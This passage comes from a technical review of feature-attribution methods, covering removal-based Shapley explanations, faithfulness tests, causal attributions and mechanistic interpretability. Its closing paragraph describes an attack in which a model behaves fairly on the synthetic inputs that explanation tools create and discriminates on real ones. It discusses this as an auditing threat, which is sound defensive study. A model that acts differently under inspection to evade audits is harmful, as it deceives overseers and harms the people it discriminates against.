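The test in the last row still favours explanations that approximate conditional removal, because a model trained with missing pixels approximates it too. The bias is less obvious here because none of the explanations used the new model. The test also measures how much information the chosen pixels carry about the digit, which may differ from what the original model uses.

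Covert and colleagues conclude that common metrics implicitly favour explanations that remove features the same way the metrics do. They advise users to watch for these hidden biases and to choose the evaluation most relevant to their purpose. The experiment strongly supports their conclusion for one classifier and one dataset. A deletion score alone therefore can't show that a method is better in general.

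### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, looked for a solution in how the model is trained. They studied text classifiers, where removing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data.

Earlier, in 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues objected that when accuracy falls after features are replaced, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

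Hase and colleagues argue that people assume an explanation reflects what the model learned to treat as evidence. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on things like the random starting weights and the designer's settings. They call explanations that rely on such inputs "socially misaligned" because these explanations convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

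Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the outputs. The model never saw the mask token during this training, so the training data could not have determined what it predicts there. Yet every explanation compares the model's output with that prediction. The training data also could not have determined the output of g at (1, −1).

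Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This closely resembles the training with missing inputs that Covert and colleagues describe. Counterfactual Training reduced accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with words removed.

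Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs to ordinary models. Using the mask token, or making the model ignore the removed positions, preserved accuracy best. Averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 accuracy points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it most resembles conditional removal. However, accuracy is an imperfect guide to how natural an input looks, because a replacement word can read naturally and still lead the model to the wrong answer.

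The new training also changed the results of the two faithfulness tests Hase and colleagues used, which are meant to show whether an explanation reflects the model. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the words the explanation selects, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when those words are removed, so higher is better. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

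Some rankings also changed after Counterfactual Training. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a method called Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 versus 20.0, where lower is better). After the training, LIME did better (27.1 versus 31.0).

Counterfactual Training helps developers who can choose how to train their model, but not an outside auditor who has to explain a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

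### Removal tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers paid closer attention to how removal affects these tests, including for language models. *ICE* (2026) compares explanations under different ways of removing words, and concludes that how faithful they appear depends on the removal method. The MNIST example has the same problem with pixels. As a partial remedy, *ICE* fills the gaps with retrieved words, but these may keep some of the meaning and make an explanation look less faithful than it is. This effect seems to vary with the language and the model. For GPT-2, an early language model, explanations of Hindi text scored higher with retrieved words than with deletion.

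*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input within a set tolerance and the model's training covered those changes. A test that masks words is therefore valid only for a model trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues recommended training on incomplete inputs, and this definition makes it a requirement.

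Researchers have also revised tests that retrain the model. In one such test, ROAR, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features from every input in a dataset, trained a new model and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than choosing features at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, blame part of this result on negative scores. A region of an image can get a negative score for one class because it is stronger evidence for another. ROAR leaves that region in place, and the retrained model learns to use it.

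Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest. Their fastest version retrains only the network's final layer and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, consistently came first among three gradient-based methods in their keep-based tests on three small image datasets.

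Cai and colleagues treat this ranking as a sign that the tests work, because theory led them to expect it. But the tests also fill removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, so they may favour it in the way Covert and colleagues described. The shared baseline doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since Integrated Gradients did little better than random on a larger transformer network.

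The measurements can also be biased. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves that when an explanation marks each part of a video as simply in or out, insertion scores, unlike deletion scores, favour explanations that mark more of the video. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, for a linear model, the best methods for deletion are also the best for insertion. In that case, doing well on both tests provides less independent support than it seems to.

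Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods built to satisfy that condition pass automatically. In the example at the start of this section, (1, 0), (3.5, −2.5) and (0.5, 0.5) all add up to 1, so this check can't be used to choose between them.

Deletion tests remain common despite these problems. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two such metrics, and concludes that the method better captures a model's causal reasoning. All 40 comparisons delete whole sentences, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would win under another kind of removal. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates attributions for six language models and acknowledges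 that deleting words can shift the input away from normal text. It notes that many implementations replace deleted words with a baseline to keep the length stable, which again requires choosing a baseline.

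## Whether attributions show causes or mechanisms

Suppose a program predicts storms from a barometer reading. Typing in a lower reading makes it predict a storm, so the reading is a cause of the output. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because the air pressure stays the same. Neither fact shows whether the program applies a formula or looks up the reading in a table. An attribution score for the reading is about the program's output, so learning about storms or the program's internal steps requires more than that score.

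### Causes of the output

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues call explaining a prediction "fundamentally a causality question" about the model, with each feature as a potential cause. They distinguish this from the question of whether a feature causes the real outcome, which is hard to determine from observational data. They compare feature removal to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill takes a circumstance to be at least part of the cause of an effect if it is the only difference between two cases and the effect occurs in only one of them.

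Mill's method fits baseline and marginal removal better than the conditional removal that Covert and colleagues favour. In the earlier example, where f = 2x1 and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, conditional removal gives x2 credit even though changing x2 alone never changes the output. That score measures the effect of knowing an input's value, which can differ from the effect of changing the input.

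Like Janzing and his co-authors, Chen and colleagues interpret marginal removal as an intervention on the model's inputs. It corresponds to editing the income field in a loan application, not getting a better-paid job, which may also change a person's savings, debts and address. This amounts to assuming a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) with no arrows between features. Chen and colleagues avoid the common name "interventional" because it is ambiguous.

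### Causal links between features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, wanted scores that do take account of causal links between features. Their value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here "do" means that someone sets the features in S to their values, and any features that depend on them change accordingly. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature. If x1 is temperature and x2 is how warm the season usually is, the model could again be f = 2x1. For the input (1, 1), the scores depend on the causal link:

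| Why x1 and x2 are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| x1 causes x2 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) |

Setting x2 to 1 changes the expected value of x1 only if x2 causes x1. Marginal and conditional scores each stay the same from row to row because neither method uses the direction of the causal link.

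Heskes and colleagues also compare two days with the same temperature, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal removal gives both predictions the same explanation, even though the winter day is warm for the season. If the temperature is exactly average for the year (x1 = 0), marginal removal scores both features 0 in any season. At that temperature in a cold season (x2 = −1), the causal scores are −0.8 for the season and +0.8 for the temperature.

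Causal Shapley values also separate direct effects from indirect ones, which work through other features. For the input (1, 1), the season's 0.8 is entirely indirect and the temperature's 1.2 is entirely direct. Marginal scores contain only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal scores therefore leave out root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features.

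Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Christopher Frye and colleagues, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For the same input, they give the season 1.6 and the temperature 0.4. Heskes and colleagues think this may suit chains of events, where people tend to blame the root cause. However, the scores can change even when the assumed cause has no effect on the other feature. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then each normally scores 0.25 for an output of 1. Assuming that x1 comes before x2 changes the scores to 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

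Chen and colleagues object that causal graphs are unknown "in the vast majority of applications" and recommend marginal and conditional removal as more practical. They accept that causal methods may be better than conditional removal when causal knowledge is available.

*Explaining by Removing* cites both Heskes and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues as options for users interested in a model's mechanism. That description fits Janzing's approach better, because Heskes's causal Shapley values can give credit to the season even though the model never uses it. Causal Shapley values also explain the prediction, not the actual number of rentals, so if the model has learned a false link between temperature and rentals, they show how the season affects that mistaken prediction.

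### Using scores to find causes in biology

Covert and colleagues tried using attributions for scientific discovery with gene activity data from 510 people with breast cancer. They trained a regularised logistic regression to predict each tumour's molecular subtype. To prevent overfitting with so few patients, they used only 100 randomly chosen genes. They then scored each gene's effect on the model's loss across the dataset.

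Most of the explanation methods they compared ranked the gene ESR1 first. To test the rankings, they trained new models on each method's top one to 20 genes and averaged the results. Shapley values based on a surrogate model, a method roughly the same as SAGE, did best overall.

Covert and colleagues then searched the literature for that method's top genes. They found documented links to breast cancer for several, including ESR1, CCNB2 and TXNL4B, and links to other cancers for DDC and GSS. They didn't use these links to judge the methods, because it is unclear what counts as a verified association. They also searched only for highly ranked genes, so the matches can't show that low-ranked genes have fewer links to cancer.

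The retrained models show that the top genes carry information about the subtype. A gene could be informative because it drives the tumour, because it responds to the tumour, or because its activity tracks that of a gene missing from the model. Covert and colleagues suggest using the scores to generate hypotheses for laboratory tests. An experiment that changes a gene's activity could help distinguish these explanations.

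An accurate model can also point to the wrong variables. de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, give an example in which the outcome is the sum of x1 and x2 plus noise, and x3 is a noisy copy of that sum. A model built from decision trees splits on x3 first because x3 has the highest correlation with the outcome. A high score for x3 would describe the model accurately, even though x3 plays no part in producing the outcome. They warn that a model may similarly leave out race because other variables stand in for it, so an audit of that one model could wrongly suggest that the data contain no racial bias.

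Their remedy is to train many models on different sets of features. This can help remove redundant variables, but it doesn't establish causes. For example, a barometer reading would still predict storms after any amount of retraining, even though it doesn't cause them.

### What additive scores leave out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values are a poor general answer to the questions people ask about models. It describes the choice between conditional and marginal removal as a catch-22, since conditional removal requires extra modelling of the data and marginal removal creates off-manifold inputs.

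One of their objections is that the scores depend on which features the explanation includes. For f = x1x2, where the features are independent and average zero, each feature scores 1/2 at the input (1, 1). If x3, an exact copy of x2, is added to the features being explained, then with conditional removal x1 scores 2/3, while x2 and x3 score 1/6 each. The score for x1 rises although the model's predictions are the same. If x2 were a sensitive trait, two auditors could report different results for the same model because only one included the copy.

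Chen and colleagues reply in their survey that the difficulty of having two popular kinds of Shapley explanation isn't specific to Shapley values, since correlated features cause trouble for many explanation methods and even for linear regression coefficients. Covert and colleagues add that users who don't want credit spread across correlated features can choose another removal method or another summary, such as asymmetric Shapley values.

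Those replies don't help with a second group of examples, in which the features are independent or the model has only one feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* contains the first two models below. The other two come from *Shapley Residuals*, a 2021 follow-up by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues. Every feature has an average of zero. Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores because no feature depends on another.

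| Model | Input | Score of each feature | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | (10, 1, 0.1) | 1/3 | Adding 1 to x3 raises the output from 1 to 11; adding 1 to x1 raises it to 1.1 |
| 2 − (x − 1)², with x standard normal | 1 | 2 | Any change to x lowers the output |
| x1 + 2x2x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | Adding 1 to x2 raises the output by 2; adding 1 to x1 raises it by 1 |
| g + d − 2gd | (1, 1) | 0 | Changing g turns a rejection into an admission |

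In the last row, g is an applicant's gender and d is one of two departments, both coded as 1 or −1. The university admits applicants whose output is above zero. Learning g alone raises the expected output by 1, but learning it after d lowers the output by 1, so the average is 0. An auditor who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that gender made no difference.

These scores are correct as averages of contributions. In the first model, the expected output stays at zero until all three values are known, which is a reasonable argument for giving them equal credit. But a score can mislead readers who take it to show what would happen if someone changed the input. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that some other explanations show users a small change that would alter the model's prediction. They argue that users would need many such examples to see each feature's influence, and that Shapley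 values summarise it more concisely.

In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues propose an extra number, the Shapley residual, as a warning. A feature's residual is zero only if the feature contributes the same amount to every subset of the other features. For the model x1 + 2x2x3, x1 has a residual of zero, but x2 and x3 do not. With conditional removal, correlation in the data can also produce a nonzero residual, even if the model has no interactions.

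Kumar and colleagues also found cancellation in a decision tree trained on real data to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For one input, the light level raised the expected probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. These effects average to a Shapley value of only −0.04. Calculating exact residuals becomes impractical beyond about 20 to 30 features, and Kumar and colleagues say that whether residuals help people make better decisions still needs testing.

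### Different steps, same scores

Even a complete description of a model's outputs wouldn't reveal its internal steps. Suppose one program adds x1 and x2 and squares the result, while another calculates x1² + 2x1x2 + x2². Both output 9 for the input (1, 2). If the features are independent and standard normal, marginal removal gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 5 in both programs.

This is true of any removal method that uses only the data and the model's outputs. Such a method gives both programs the same v(S) for every subset S, so any summary of those values is also the same. Lin, Covert and Lee treated a version of this property, weak implementation invariance, as desirable. It stops the scores from depending on how someone wrote the program, but it also means they can't show which steps the program takes.

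Methods that use a model's internal structure can break this rule. One version of SHAP for decision trees handles an absent feature by following each branch in proportion to how much of the data went that way. Suppose two trees both output 1 only when x1 and x2 are 1, but one checks x1 first and the other checks x2 first. In the data, 40% of cases are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 10% each. For the input (1, 1), the tree that checks x1 first gives x1 a score of 0.45 and x2 a score of 0.15, and the other tree gives the reverse. The scores reflect the order of the checks, but a reader would probably think one feature matters three times as much as the other.

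### Looking inside the model

Covert and colleagues note that removal can explain a hidden layer of a neural network or any other node in a computation. The method still removes input features, but it explains the node's value instead of the model's output. The first squaring program has a node that holds x1 + x2. For the input (1, 2), the node's value is 3, and marginal removal gives the features scores of 1 and 2. The second program has no such node, so this kind of analysis can distinguish the two programs.

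Scores for a node show which inputs affect it, but not whether the final output depends on it. To find that out, a researcher has to change or remove the node itself. Chen and colleagues mention work that does this by applying Shapley values to neurons instead of features. The choice of removal method matters here too, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average can create a combination of activity that never occurs in normal use.

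Mechanistic interpretability takes this internal approach further. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as trying to understand a neural network by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Deleting "Dallas" from the question would probably change the answer whether the model had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

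Researchers have found evidence of the intermediate step in questions of this kind. Small sets of neurons encoded the mapping from a city to its state, and altering their activity changed the model's answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. The researchers traced these circuits with gradient-based attribution, so attribution can help find mechanisms when applied to internal components.

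Other researchers first train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity into simpler parts. As with surrogate models, the analysis then describes the original model only as well as the second network reproduces it.

Covert's later work has been on other topics. His dissertation presents explanations as tools for understanding decisions, debugging models and discovering knowledge from data. ML Anthology's page *Covert, Ian Connick* lists papers from 2024 and 2025 on feature selection, the value of individual training examples and vision-language models. A copy of Covert's homepage describes him as a researcher at OpenAI. None of these sources gives his views on mechanistic interpretability or AI safety.

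### Consequences for auditing

Input attribution requires less access to a model than internal analysis does. An outside auditor can calculate baseline or marginal scores for a lender's model just by running it on chosen inputs, but would need access to the network itself to trace its neurons.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) list questions that data scientists might ask, such as whether someone processed a feature incorrectly or whether the model relies on a spurious correlation. They doubt that Shapley values answer any of them directly. The earlier SAGE experiments with corrupted bank marketing data are partial evidence against this view, although the researchers needed scores from clean data for comparison. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2019 user study that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

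Internal access would be most useful against a developer who is trying to deceive the auditor. The attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues works because the model behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that some explanation methods create but discriminates on real ones. Someone who can inspect the program could look for the part that separates real inputs from artificial ones, though it may be hard to find in a large neural network.
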